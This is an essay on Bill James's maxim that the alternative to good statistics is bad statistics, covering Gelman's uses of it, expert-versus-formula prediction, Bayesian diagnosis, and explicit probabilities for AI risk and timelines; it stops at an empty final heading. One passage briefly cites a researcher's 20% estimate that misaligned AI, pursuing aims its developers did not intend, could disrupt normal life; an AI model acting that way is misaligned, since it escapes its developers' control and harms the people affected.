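# "The alternative to good statistics is not no statistics": Bill James's maxim and the case for explicit estimates

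## What Bill James said and how Andrew Gelman passed it on

Andrew Gelman, an American statistician, has for years repeated a remark by the American baseball writer Bill James: the alternative to good statistics is not "no statistics" but "bad statistics". The maxim is aimed at people who distrust statistics and prefer to judge by experience, character or eye. Such people still believe that one player hits more often than another, or that some kind of accident is rare, and they base those beliefs on whatever figures they have come across. Gelman has applied the maxim outside baseball, in arguments about newspaper columnists, political theory and election forecasts. The same reasoning bears on whether people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) should put numbers on the chance of a disaster, or on the date when very capable systems will arrive. They disagree about this, and their case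 is harder because they have nothing like baseball's records to work from.

An explicit estimate is a number that somebody states openly, so that others can check it, combine it with other numbers and later compare it with what happened. An implicit estimate is a judgement of how large, frequent or likely something is that guides a conclusion without being stated as a number. A baseball manager who keeps sending his runners to steal second base has some idea of how often they make it, even if he couldn't say how often. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 expressing how strongly a person expects an event, including one that can happen only once, such as a particular election. Most baseball statistics are counts of things that happened rather than subjective probabilities.

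### James and the *Baseball Abstract*

James started writing about baseball while working nights at a Kansas pork-and-beans cannery, according to The New Republic, and he published the first of his annual *Baseball Abstracts* in 1977. In *Xavier University Business School Speech*, James (2017) recalled that a magazine would pay him about $60 for a routine article but would not take articles that tested accepted beliefs. So he published the annual himself and sold it from his house. By 1983 it was selling more than 100,000 copies a year. He called his work sabermetrics, after the initials of the Society for American Baseball Research.

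James checked claims made by baseball people against the records, a method so simple that he has wondered why anyone objected to it. For example, most baseball people said that runners steal more easily against right-handed pitchers, but one star of the day argued the opposite. James counted the stolen bases in the box scores, the printed summaries of each game, and found that the majority was right. He said that sportswriters of the time never did this and asked a veteran player instead.

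Other beliefs held up less well. Speaking to the statistics department at the University of Kansas, James said that the experts all "knew" a player's best years to be 28 to 32, but that 27-year-olds hit 68% more home runs in the major leagues than 32-year-olds. (He was comparing totals, so some of that gap must come from players who are out of the league by 32.) The experts had made a claim about quantities without counting. In the same talk, James said he had no credentials as a statistician and explained, "My job is to find questions about baseball that have objective answers."

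### Two hitters

Two invented hitters, each with 600 turns at the plate in a season, show what "bad statistics" meant in this setting. If the pitcher throws four bad pitches, a walk sends the batter to first base. Apart from a few rarer outcomes, every other turn at the plate counts as an at-bat. A hitter's total bases count one for a single, two for a double, three for a triple and four for a home run.

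| | Hitter A | Hitter B |
|---|---|---|
| Plate appearances | 600 | 600 |
| At-bats | 570 | 510 |
| Hits | 171 | 138 |
| Walks | 30 | 90 |
| Total bases | 240 | 225 |
| Batting average (hits / at-bats) | .300 | .271 |
| Times on base / plate appearances | .335 | .380 |
| Runs created | 80.4 | 85.5 |

The last row uses a formula that James introduced in 1978 to estimate how many runs a hitter puts on the scoreboard:

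runs created = (hits + walks) × total bases / (at-bats + walks)

For A that is 201 × 240 / 600 = 80.4, and for B it is 228 × 225 / 600 = 85.5. The first factor is how often the hitter gets on base, the second measures his power, and the division adjusts for how many chances he had. The formula is crude but it works. James told his Kansas audience that in 2009, 26 of the 30 major league teams scored within 5% of the runs it predicted.

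B's lead of 5.1 runs is about 6%, just outside that margin, and is worth half a win over a season by the usual rule of ten runs to a win. B's advantage is larger per out, because B makes 372 outs to A's 399. A team gets only 27 outs in a nine-inning game, and for every 27 outs, B creates 6.2 runs and A creates 5.4.

A fan who dismisses all this might say that A is obviously the better hitter, because you only have to watch him. If you press him for a reason, he will probably mention that A hit .300. That is a true statistic, but it measures how often A gets a hit in an at-bat, not how much he helps his team score. It also leaves out walks, so the fan who relies on it has implicitly estimated the value of B's sixty extra walks at zero. He would hardly defend that estimate if someone put it to him, but it decides the argument because he never has to state it.

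### Bad statistics from statisticians

A more elaborate number is not always a better one. In *Bill James does model checking* (2016), Gelman quoted James on Glenn Hubbard, a second baseman whom the reference book *Total Baseball* rated above Pete Rose and Sandy Koufax. James called the conclusion "every bit as preposterous as it seems" and traced it largely to the rating's failure to adjust for Hubbard's pitchers. They gave up a great many ground balls, so Hubbard had far more chances than most to make plays, and the rating credited him with the surplus. The bad statistics came from people who worked with statistics professionally, and James began to suspect them because the result looked absurd to anyone who knew the players.

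James also gave the warning in general terms when he answered questions from readers of the *Freakonomics* blog, saying that baseball statistics "are always trying to mislead you" and that not being misled is a constant battle. His example was pitchers' win-loss records, in particular Storm Davis's in 1989. A pitcher's wins depend heavily on how many runs his teammates score for him, and in the 1970s nobody published that figure. James once spent about fifty hours going through a season's box scores to work it out for every starting pitcher, and then could not sell the article. In the same exchange, he said that judgments of college and minor league players should rest 95% on scouts and 5% on statistics, because statistics show who is good now but are nearly useless for telling who will improve.

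### Gelman's versions

Gelman, who teaches statistics and political science at Columbia University, read his first James book in 1984 and took his first statistics class in 1985. He has said the *Abstracts* did much to form him as a statistician. He gave his fullest account of the maxim in a January 2011 interview for Five Books' *The best books on Statistics*. He said James had a running feud with baseball writers who held that the game was about athleticism and heart and that numbers missed the point. Yet when these writers talked about their favourite players, they would say that so-and-so batted .300. "They're still using the written record," Gelman said. His point depends on those writers having really argued this way.

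Four months later, in an essay for the website Baseball Prospectus, Gelman listed the maxim as one of his two favourite James lines but described a different occasion for it. In this version, James was answering "some humanist type" who had been going on about all the truths that are not in the numbers. Gelman added that people who argue against statistical reasoning often end up relying on whatever numbers they have to hand, and adjust them too much or too little because they want to avoid anything systematic. This is more careful than the maxim, because "often" allows for people who truly do without numbers and the maxim as worded does not.

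On the political science site Good Authority, Gelman applied the idea to an article about American elections by the political theorist David Runciman. Gelman granted that political science has room for work without numbers, but he objected that Runciman's article relied on statistics "all over the place" and that Runciman neither understood them nor seemed to know that he didn't. He compared Runciman to the fans who hate sabermetrics and form their opinions from batting averages. Gelman opened the piece with the words "to paraphrase Bill James", and his paraphrase drops the word "good", so that the alternative to *doing statistics* is doing bad statistics. The usual wording is better because it contrasts good statistics with bad and leaves open who is producing which, as the Hubbard rating requires. The paraphrase makes it sound as if bad statistics come only from people who decline to do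 real statistics.

Gelman used the maxim in *A world without statistics*, a July 2014 blog post that is otherwise rather sceptical about how much statistics matters. In baseball, the offenders were now commentators who backed up silly arguments with numbers picked without context. In politics, he named the *New York Times* columnist David Brooks as a proudly humanistic pundit who might support his views with invented figures, or with unchecked figures that were too good to be true.

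By this point "bad statistics" covers several different faults. The fan with his .300 uses a correct number to answer the wrong question. Gelman accused Runciman of using numbers he did not understand, and Brooks of using numbers that may be false. A fact-checker could deal with the complaint against Brooks without knowing any statistics, but checking facts would not help the fan.

Gelman took the maxim furthest from baseball in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). He was replying to the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who had argued that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to test whether published win probabilities are any good. Gelman cited James and answered that political professionals, journalists and gamblers will make such forecasts regardless, and that he saw no shame in trying to do it well. Grimmer and his colleagues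 calculated that a forecaster who picks the winner 85% of the time would need, on average, 48 years of elections to stand out from a pundit who is right half the time. Gelman objected that they were scoring only wins and losses. A forecast also predicts the margin of the vote, and the margins in lopsided years such as 1984 are enough to show that serious forecasts beat a coin flip. He conceded their other point, that the data will never be able to pick the best among several reasonable forecasts. James could find out within one season whether his formula was off, whereas election forecasters assign probabilities to single events and have only a short record to check them against. The maxim is still a reason to forecast elections carefully, but it is much less useful for deciding which careful forecast to believe.

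### Where the wording comes from

In 2014 Gelman said that James "wrote" the line. He has also called it a phrase James has, a point James made in reply to someone, and a remark. He did not name a book, year or page on any of these occasions. In *A statistician rereads Bill James*, the blog post announcing his Baseball Prospectus essay, Gelman (2011) asked anyone who knew James to forward the essay to him, but commenters supplied no reference. The early replies to Gelman's 2014 post are about insurance, codebreaking and the scientific method, not the source of the line. Web searches turn up no text by James that contains the sentence, whether from the *Abstracts*, the later books or his own site, Bill James Online. That is weak evidence that he never wrote it, since he has published more than two dozen books and search engines cover only a fraction of what is in print. For now, Gelman is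 the only known source for the wording.

Gelman also does not repeat James's accounts exactly. In the Five Books interview, he said the raw figures on players' peak years seemed to support the experts until James noticed that only the best players last past 30 and followed individual careers instead. James, telling the same story in Kansas, said that the experts' belief did not match the data in any way. Both accounts put the peak at 27, and they may both describe some stage of the work. Still, Gelman changed the story in retelling it, so he may well have polished the wording of the maxim too.

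The thought behind the sentence is certainly James's. In the 2017 speech he said that part of his field's work is clearing up misconceptions that come from misreading statistics, and he gave an example that fits the maxim closely. Right-handed batters generally do better against left-handed pitchers than against right-handers. If one of them hits .260 against right-handers and .420 against left-handers in a season, baseball people will talk about his special gift for hitting left-handers. James thinks such a gift almost never exists. He thinks the advantage is roughly the same for everybody, and the .420 is a fluke from a small number of at-bats. He said baseball professionals make this mistake many times a day.

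## Why rejecting formal statistics leaves informal ones, and when those are worse

James's maxim combines two claims. The first is that anyone who reaches a conclusion about how much, how often or how likely has relied on an estimate, stated or not. The second is that the unstated estimate is usually worse. A person can accept the first claim without the second. A doctor might admit that she relies on rough frequencies in her head and still trust them over a formula.

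### Estimates nobody states

This argument arose in medicine before it did in baseball. The English epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, an early advocate of randomised trials, complained in 1952 about colleagues who said that statisticians had nothing to count because every patient is unique. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes his answer that if this is true, "the bottom falls out of the clinical approach as well as the statistical". Doctors also choose treatments based on what happened to earlier patients, whether there were three or twenty.

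The psychologist Gordon Allport had taken the other side ten years earlier. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular one doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so, because his chances depend on the pattern of his own life. Recht points out that Allport still speaks of the boy's "chances". Allport was right that somebody who knows the boy well might make a better estimate than 80%. But anyone who thinks this boy is more likely than most to stop offending must have some idea, drawn from other boys, of how boys like him turn out.

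Gelman pointed out that James himself had relied on an unstated frequency. In the 2001 edition of his *Historical Abstract*, James described the former ballplayer Johnny Pesky, who at 75 was trim and bursting with energy, and remarked, "You rarely meet anybody like that who isn't an ex-athlete." Gelman replied that he had met 75-year-olds like that and none of them was an ex-athlete. James's remark contains no number, but it is a claim about how often something happens, and although he wrote "you", he based it on the people he happens to know.

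Invented figures show how far this can mislead. If 20% of ex-athletes and 5% of other people are that lively at 75, and 80 of every 100 people James meets at that age are ex-athletes, then he meets 16 lively ex-athletes and one other lively person, so 94% of the lively ones are ex-athletes. For somebody who meets one ex-athlete in every 200 people that age, the share is 2%. Both could correctly believe that athletes age better, which Gelman did not dispute. James, who had spent his career correcting this sort of mistake in others, wrongly treated his acquaintances as representative of everybody's.

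### A positive mammogram

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in May 2013 that even invented numbers can beat intuition, in the Slate Star Codex essay *If It’s Worth Doing, It’s Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*. He had watched a student at a workshop refuse to suppose that a computer has a 5% chance of breaking down each month, objecting that any figure would be made up. Alexander thought the 5% was still informative, because it meant that computers seldom break in a given month. But he saw that this only makes the number better than knowing nothing, and that a more serious objection is that intuition is better than both. He answered that objection with a standard problem about breast cancer.

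In the version given by *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 1% of the women who attend a screening have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women who have it and for 9.6% of the women who don't. How likely is it that a woman with a positive result has cancer? Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, while 990 do not and about 95 of those test positive. So 8 of the 103 positive results are real, or 7.8%. Bayes' rule is the same sum written as a formula:

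P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078

Most doctors say about 80%, according to Alexander. The original evidence for this came from the physician David Eddy, who put a nearly identical problem to what he called "an informal group of approximately 100 physicians", as *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* reports.

Suppose a doctor knows the test but has forgotten how common the disease is. Bayes' rule gives her 20% if she guesses 3%, and 48% if she guesses 10%. Both answers are too high, but they are much closer to the correct 7.8% than 80% is.

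It is possible to work out how bad her guess can get before she would do better to trust her gut. The easiest way is to use odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In that form Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often women with cancer test positive than women without it, here 0.80 / 0.096, or 8.3. If the doctor's guess makes the odds before the test five times too high, the odds after the test will be five times too high as well. The correct odds after the test are 8 to 95, or 0.084. The intuitive answer of 80% means odds of 4, which is about 47 times too high. Her answer will be closer than that if her guess puts the odds off by a smaller factor, so she could guess a prevalence as high as 32% and still do better than intuition.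 If she also has to guess the likelihood ratio, and errs in the same direction both times, the errors multiply. In general, guessed inputs help when they cause a smaller error in the answer than unaided judgement would.

Doctors do not always meet it. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners, about half of them still in training. Each read descriptions of four patients and estimated the chance of disease before a test and after a positive result. The fifth column below is calculated from their median estimates, using Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratios the researchers took from the medical literature.

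| Disease | True chance before test | Practitioners' guess before test | Practitioners' unaided answer after positive test | Same guess put through Bayes' rule | True chance after positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 80% | 95% | 91% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 50% | 41–63% | 3–9% |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 1–4.4% | 10% | 70% | 18–23% | 2–11% |
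| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 20% | 80% | 69% | 0–8.3% |

The calculation would have helped a great deal with the heart patient and hardly at all with the other three. For breast cancer, the practitioners' guess at the prevalence was about twenty times too high, so applying Bayes' rule to it would have produced an error as large as the one they made without the rule. They were less wrong about the mammogram, where their answers implied a median likelihood ratio of 44, compared with 13 to 33 in the literature. Looking up the prevalence would have helped them more than the formula, because the correct prevalence combined with their ratio of 44 gives a probability of cancer of 8–12%.

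Bayes' rule would have made the estimates of family doctors in Istanbul less accurate. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 414 doctors interviewed put the chance of breast cancer at 10% before a mammogram and 50% after a positive one. Starting from 10% and using the likelihood ratios from the American survey, the rule gives between 59% and 79%, which is further from the truth than the doctors' intuitive 50%.

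Both surveys also included a question that supplied every number needed. In the American version, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test catches every case but also flags 5% of healthy people. The chance that a person who tests positive has the disease is about 2%, but the median answer in both countries was 95%. So doctors can get the arithmetic wrong even when they have all the numbers, and in this case Bayes' rule would have given them the right answer.

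Alexander ended his essay with milder advice than he began with. He recommended running the numbers to get a second opinion, one that lacks common sense but doesn't share our biases. A reader complained that the first half had taken a different position, that made-up numbers are simply better than intuition. The surveys fit the milder position better.

### Formulas against experts

A much larger body of research compares experts with formulas on the same cases. It goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 such comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one, after correcting Meehl's scoring of one study he had first counted in the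 experts' favor.

Some of the formulas were very simple. For a 1928 study of 3,000 men on parole in Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age and type of offence, and counted how many were in each man's favour. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one reoffended, and of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. In another early study, college counsellors predicted first-year grades after interviewing each student and reading a thick file. An equation that used only high school record and an aptitude test predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

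In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) asked how crude a formula could be and still predict better than people do. He compared predictions with outcomes using correlations, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of psychology students had a correlation of 0.19 with professors' later ratings of the same students, though he could use only 23 students for that comparison. A formula that equally weighted test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48.

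In another of his examples, 80 graduate students at Illinois predicted the first-year grades of other students from ten facts about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Dawes and a colleague then generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, requiring only that each fact count in the right direction. These formulas averaged 0.51, and a formula with equal weights reached 0.60.

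Dawes's explanation was that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In the clearest example he cited, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features, and rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did.

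*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Grove and Meehl counted 64 studies that favoured the formula, 64 that were about equal and 8 that favoured the experts. A study counted as favouring one side only if the gap was at least as large as 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information that went into the formula and more.

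Newer reviews are more mixed. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, covered 31 studies with 45,673 judgements about criminal reoffending and found, as older reviews had, that scoring tools predicted better than unaided judgement. In medicine, Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies of doctors and formulas predicting how patients would fare. Given one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, the typical formula ranked the first as the higher risk 73% of the time, and the typical doctor 71%. Out of 124 direct comparisons, 35 favoured the doctors and 31 the formulas. The formulas did better on calibration, which means that things given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. However, only four studies compared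 calibration, and the reviewers judged nearly all of the 41 to be at high risk of bias. If the pattern is real, doctors know well enough which patients are in more danger but not how much danger they are in. That would be a reason to distrust implicit estimates of size more than implicit judgements of which of two things is bigger.

Recht thinks the formulas were bound to win, because of how researchers score the contest. Take a group of people who look identical in the data, and suppose a fraction q of them reoffend. A forecaster gives each of them the same probability p. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, where lower is better. For this group it is

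q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and it is lowest when p equals q. If 30% of the group reoffend, a forecaster who says 30% for everyone scores 0.21, and one who is sure that nobody will scores 0.30. The best possible forecast is the group's own rate, and a table of past cases is a good way to find that rate so long as the future resembles the past. When it doesn't, the table goes out of date. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while some medical risk scores go unrevised for decades.

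An expert can still beat a statistical table by noticing something it leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that clinicians notice such facts, but he wanted someone to count how often they are right when they call a case an exception.

All these tasks recur, and somebody eventually learns the outcomes. Dawes considered the objection that results might differ for important outcomes in the distant future. He replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that nobody had given a reason why formulas' predictions should get worse faster than people's. That is a fair argument, but not an empirical result. The studies also leave a gap in the case for the maxim, because the experts in them stated their predictions too. The formulas differed in how they combined the information. A person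 who writes down "30%" on a hunch has made an explicit estimate without using any method that Meehl or Dawes found to be better.

### When the formula is wrong

James's intuition led him to check *Total Baseball*'s rating of Glenn Hubbard, and he found the fault by counting. One reader of Gelman's post about James's dismissal of the rating asked why anyone needs the calculation if an unstated judgement can overrule it. But James supported his explanation, the ground balls, with the team's fielding records. The Atlanta Braves had led the National League in assists, the throws and touches that help put a runner out, for three years running. Another reader added that James also checked what people who saw Hubbard play every day had thought of him, which was that he was a useful player on a decent team.

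In a post on Good Authority, Gelman wrote that Pete Palmer, the analyst behind the rating, seemed too attached to his formula and kept it even when it gave silly results. He thought James had the opposite weakness by the late 1980s. Gelman guessed that James had been right so often when others were wrong that he began to trust his hunches without analysis. In 1988, James described the outfielder Phil Bradley as possibly the best player in baseball.

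In the 2014 post where he quoted the maxim, Gelman also conceded that much of science can do without statistics. Newton and Einstein did not need it for their theories, and nobody needs it to see that penicillin works. This is compatible with the case for calculation, because when a drug saves most of the patients who would otherwise die, even a careless estimate of its effect leads to the right conclusion. His other concession is a stronger objection. He wrote that researchers often use statistics as a substitute for careful observation and precise measurement, which he called "a horrible thing to do". Good analysis cannot fix a study that measures the wrong thing, and readers may trust such a study more than an honest impression.

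### Varying the guess

The first commenter under Alexander's essay said that anyone who makes up numbers has a duty to do a sensitivity analysis, which means changing a calculation's inputs to see whether its conclusion changes. Otherwise a decision can depend on a tiny difference between two made-up numbers. Another commenter objected that a strict requirement would put people off using numbers at all, which would be worse, and proposed a lighter rule of distrusting any surprising conclusion that depends on a probability below 1 in 10,000. Alexander agreed that such analyses are better than none, perhaps with that caveat. He said the aim should be to test whether the arbitrariness of the made-up numbers is greater than the expected error of intuition.

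The doctor who has forgotten the prevalence of breast cancer can quickly try a range of values. For prevalences from 0.3% to 3%, the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram runs from 2% to 20%. Her patient probably does not have cancer, and that conclusion holds for any prevalence below about 11%. But if she would order a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 5%, she can't decide from this range whether to order one. She has to find out whether the prevalence is above or below 0.6%, which she can look up.

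Long calculations are less reliable. The commenter James Goulding warned that multiplying ten or twenty guesses may give a worse answer than a direct hunch. If ten guesses are each too high by a factor of two, their product is too high by a factor of 1,024. Even if each guess is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of two, the product will typically be off by a factor of about nine.

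The commenter who asked for sensitivity analysis also gave an example of a decision that seems to need an estimate but may not. Someone considering an extended warranty on a computer could guess the chance of a breakdown, or work out how high it would have to be for the warranty to be worth buying. Or they could decline on the grounds that the manufacturer knows the failure rate and would not sell the warranty at a loss. They would not have to estimate how often computers break. Their conclusion would still depend on the failure rate, but the manufacturer has already estimated it and set the price accordingly.

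## The case for putting numbers on AI risk and timelines

People who favour explicit estimates argue that anyone who refuses to give a probability still acts on one when making a decision. A computer buyer can rely on the manufacturer to estimate the failure rate, because the manufacturer has seen thousands of machines break down. Nobody has that kind of experience with AI disasters, but governments still have to decide what to do about them. If a legislature votes down safety tests because "nobody can know the risk", its decision makes sense only if the risk is small, the tests would do little good, or something else matters more.

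The same argument applies to AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. According to the mathematician Timothy Gowers in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he left because he feared human extinction and saw little future for the kind of research he liked doing. A student who starts a mathematics doctorate the same year is betting that such research does have a future, even if she has never thought about when AI might be able to do it.

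This reasoning underlies James's maxim, but web searches turn up nobody who quotes the maxim in the AI debate. The nearest connection is the forecaster Nate Silver, who wrote about baseball before he turned to elections. The Washington Examiner's *Bill James and the Dangers of Ignorance* calls him the most famous of James's intellectual heirs. According to the blog post *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Silver's book *On the Edge* (2024) has a 56-page chapter on p(doom), the field's term for the chance that AI will wipe out all or nearly all of humanity.

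Gelman does not seem to have published a p(doom). An economist asked him why AI companies report safety test results without margins of error. In his reply, in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), he said he did not know enough about such tests to explain it. He advised developers to rerun their models from different starting points to get a rough lower limit on the uncertainty, and to model how they collected their data. This advice is about measuring existing systems and does not address how to estimate what future ones will do.

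### What a refusal implies

Suppose a precaution costs C and a disaster would cost L. Without the precaution, the disaster has probability p. The precaution removes a share r of that probability and leaves p(1 − r). Somebody who compares expected costs, meaning each cost multiplied by its probability, will decline the precaution if

pL < C + p(1 − r)L

The left side is the expected loss from doing nothing. The right side is the price of the precaution plus the expected loss that remains. Rearranged, this becomes

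p < C / (rL)

Suppose a programme of AI safety tests would cost $2 billion and halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. An official who rejects it because it costs more than the expected loss it would prevent must think the chance of disaster without the tests is below 2 billion / (0.5 × 1 trillion), or 0.4%. She may never have thought of that figure, and her decision is consistent with any estimate below it, whether 0.3% or one in a million.

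The limit also depends on how effective she thinks the tests are. If she puts the probability of disaster at 10%, she can still consistently refuse if she believes the tests would remove less than 2% of that probability. Her refusal commits her only to believing that p times r, the amount by which the tests would lower the probability, is less than 0.2 percentage points. Some critics think restrictions on AI development would make a disaster more likely. For them r is negative, so refusing is right whatever p is.

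Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The figure is the same whether the probability falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 1% to 0.9%. He agreed to advise Tsimerman's new safety institute while admitting that he did not know how worried to be. That was reasonable, because advising requires little of him and even a small chance of helping would justify it.

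If the official's programme cost only $2 million, her refusal would imply a probability below four in a million. People rarely have good grounds for such confidence. In experiments with true-or-false questions, people who said they had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong were wrong about 5% of the time. Such small probabilities are reasonable for a lottery because the number of tickets is known, but nobody can count the ways AI might develop.

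None of this applies to an official who decides on other grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who agrees might oppose a ban on releasing AI models openly while privately putting the risk at 5%. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* that ignorance can also be handled rigorously without probabilities. But a very cautious official would accept the tests at probabilities well under 0.4%, just as a homeowner might pay more for insurance than she expects to lose, so the official's refusal would imply an even lower probability.

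So people who decline to give a number aren't necessarily acting on an unstated one. The arithmetic is still useful for finding out why someone refuses. You can ask the official whether she thinks the disaster is very unlikely, doubts the tests, or objects on principle, and each answer calls for a different reply.

### What "unlikely" means

People who avoid numbers still use words such as "unlikely", and Scott Alexander's first argument for numbers in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) is that these words are too vague. He imagines experts telling the space agencies that a Mars landing by 2050 is unlikely. They might mean that it would take great effort and very good luck, or that everyone working on it is a fraud. If they say "very unlikely", that could also describe reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy. "Unlikely" covers both a 5% chance and a 25% chance,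 and many agencies would plan differently for the two.

In 1951, American intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officials responsible for the report, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In 1964 he proposed fixed meanings for such expressions, so that "probable", for example, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. In a later experiment, 23 NATO officers gave percentages for a list of similar phrases, and their figures for the same phrase often differed widely.

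In November 2026, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris used nearly the same words as Kent's analysts. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes him as seeing "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year, problems with misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) will prevent people from going about life normally. Without the number, a reader who understood the phrase as Kent did would have thought Shlegeris meant about 65%.

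Wennerberg complains that Shlegeris buries his warning under dry qualifiers, and says that protesters with posters reading "AI will kill us all" at least make the point clearly. The posters do show what the protesters fear, but a reader deciding whether to change her plans also needs to know how likely they think that outcome is, and the posters sound certain.

Numbers also make it easier to follow how an opinion changes. In December 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus asked its users whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% by 15 December and 45% on 28 January, when President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". It reached 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. People who relied on the news had to work out whether "distinct possibility" meant a higher or lower chance than the phrase the previous official had used.

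All this evidence is about communication. A number tells readers more exactly what somebody believes, but the belief may still be wrong.

### What good forecasters' numbers have

Alexander's second argument is that good forecasters' probabilities are more accurate than arbitrary numbers. Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, might tell a client that there is a 17% chance of Biden being impeached. Alexander points out that events to which the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, that other good forecasters would arrive at a similar number, and that the team would raise its estimate if impeachment became more likely. An oil company that used the team's estimates would make better decisions than one that picked numbers at random.

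Alexander's oil company example is too easy a test, since hardly any company picks numbers at random. A fairer test would compare the team with an experienced trader who has a feel for politics, but Alexander does not make that comparison. The other properties he cites are more impressive, but the first of them, calibration, is easy to achieve without making useful forecasts. Suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 questions, and 24 of the events happen. The first says 24% every time. The second says 80% for 20 events, of which 16 happen, and 10% for the other 80, of which 8 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second can tell the likely events from the unlikely ones. Her Brier score is therefore better (lower is better), at 0.104 compared with 0.182 for the first forecaster. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25.

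The Brier score also makes it possible to work out how much a vague or rounded number costs. Rearranged, the score of a forecaster who always says p about events that happen with frequency q is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second part is the penalty for giving the wrong number, which is much larger for misreading a word like "unlikely" than for rounding. If someone takes "unlikely" to mean 5% when the true frequency is 25%, the error adds 0.04 to a score that would otherwise be 0.188, making it about a fifth worse. Rounding 23% to 20% adds only 0.0009, or half a percent.

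Alexander says the last digit is still worth having because studies, which he does not name, show that when the best forecasters say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than 20%. Distinguishing 23% from 20% with reasonable confidence takes more than 700 forecasts of 23%. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) had enough data in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* because they used forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament. When they rounded the forecasts to the coarser steps that ordinary probability phrases allow, accuracy fell.

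Most questions in such forecasting tournaments have deadlines within months. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far their performance drops on other kinds. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran many of the tournaments, improved forecasting by defining each event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting to see what happened. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford writes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans.

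Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of different sizes, starting from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller disasters, and the results may be evidence of how reliable the forecasts of larger ones are. But the Brier score is a weak test of forecasts of rare events. If a kind of disaster happens 1% of the time and a forecaster says 0.1%, the error adds less than 0.0001 to the average penalty. Yet the official with the $2 billion programme should accept it at 1% and refuse it at 0.1%.

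### Precision and authority

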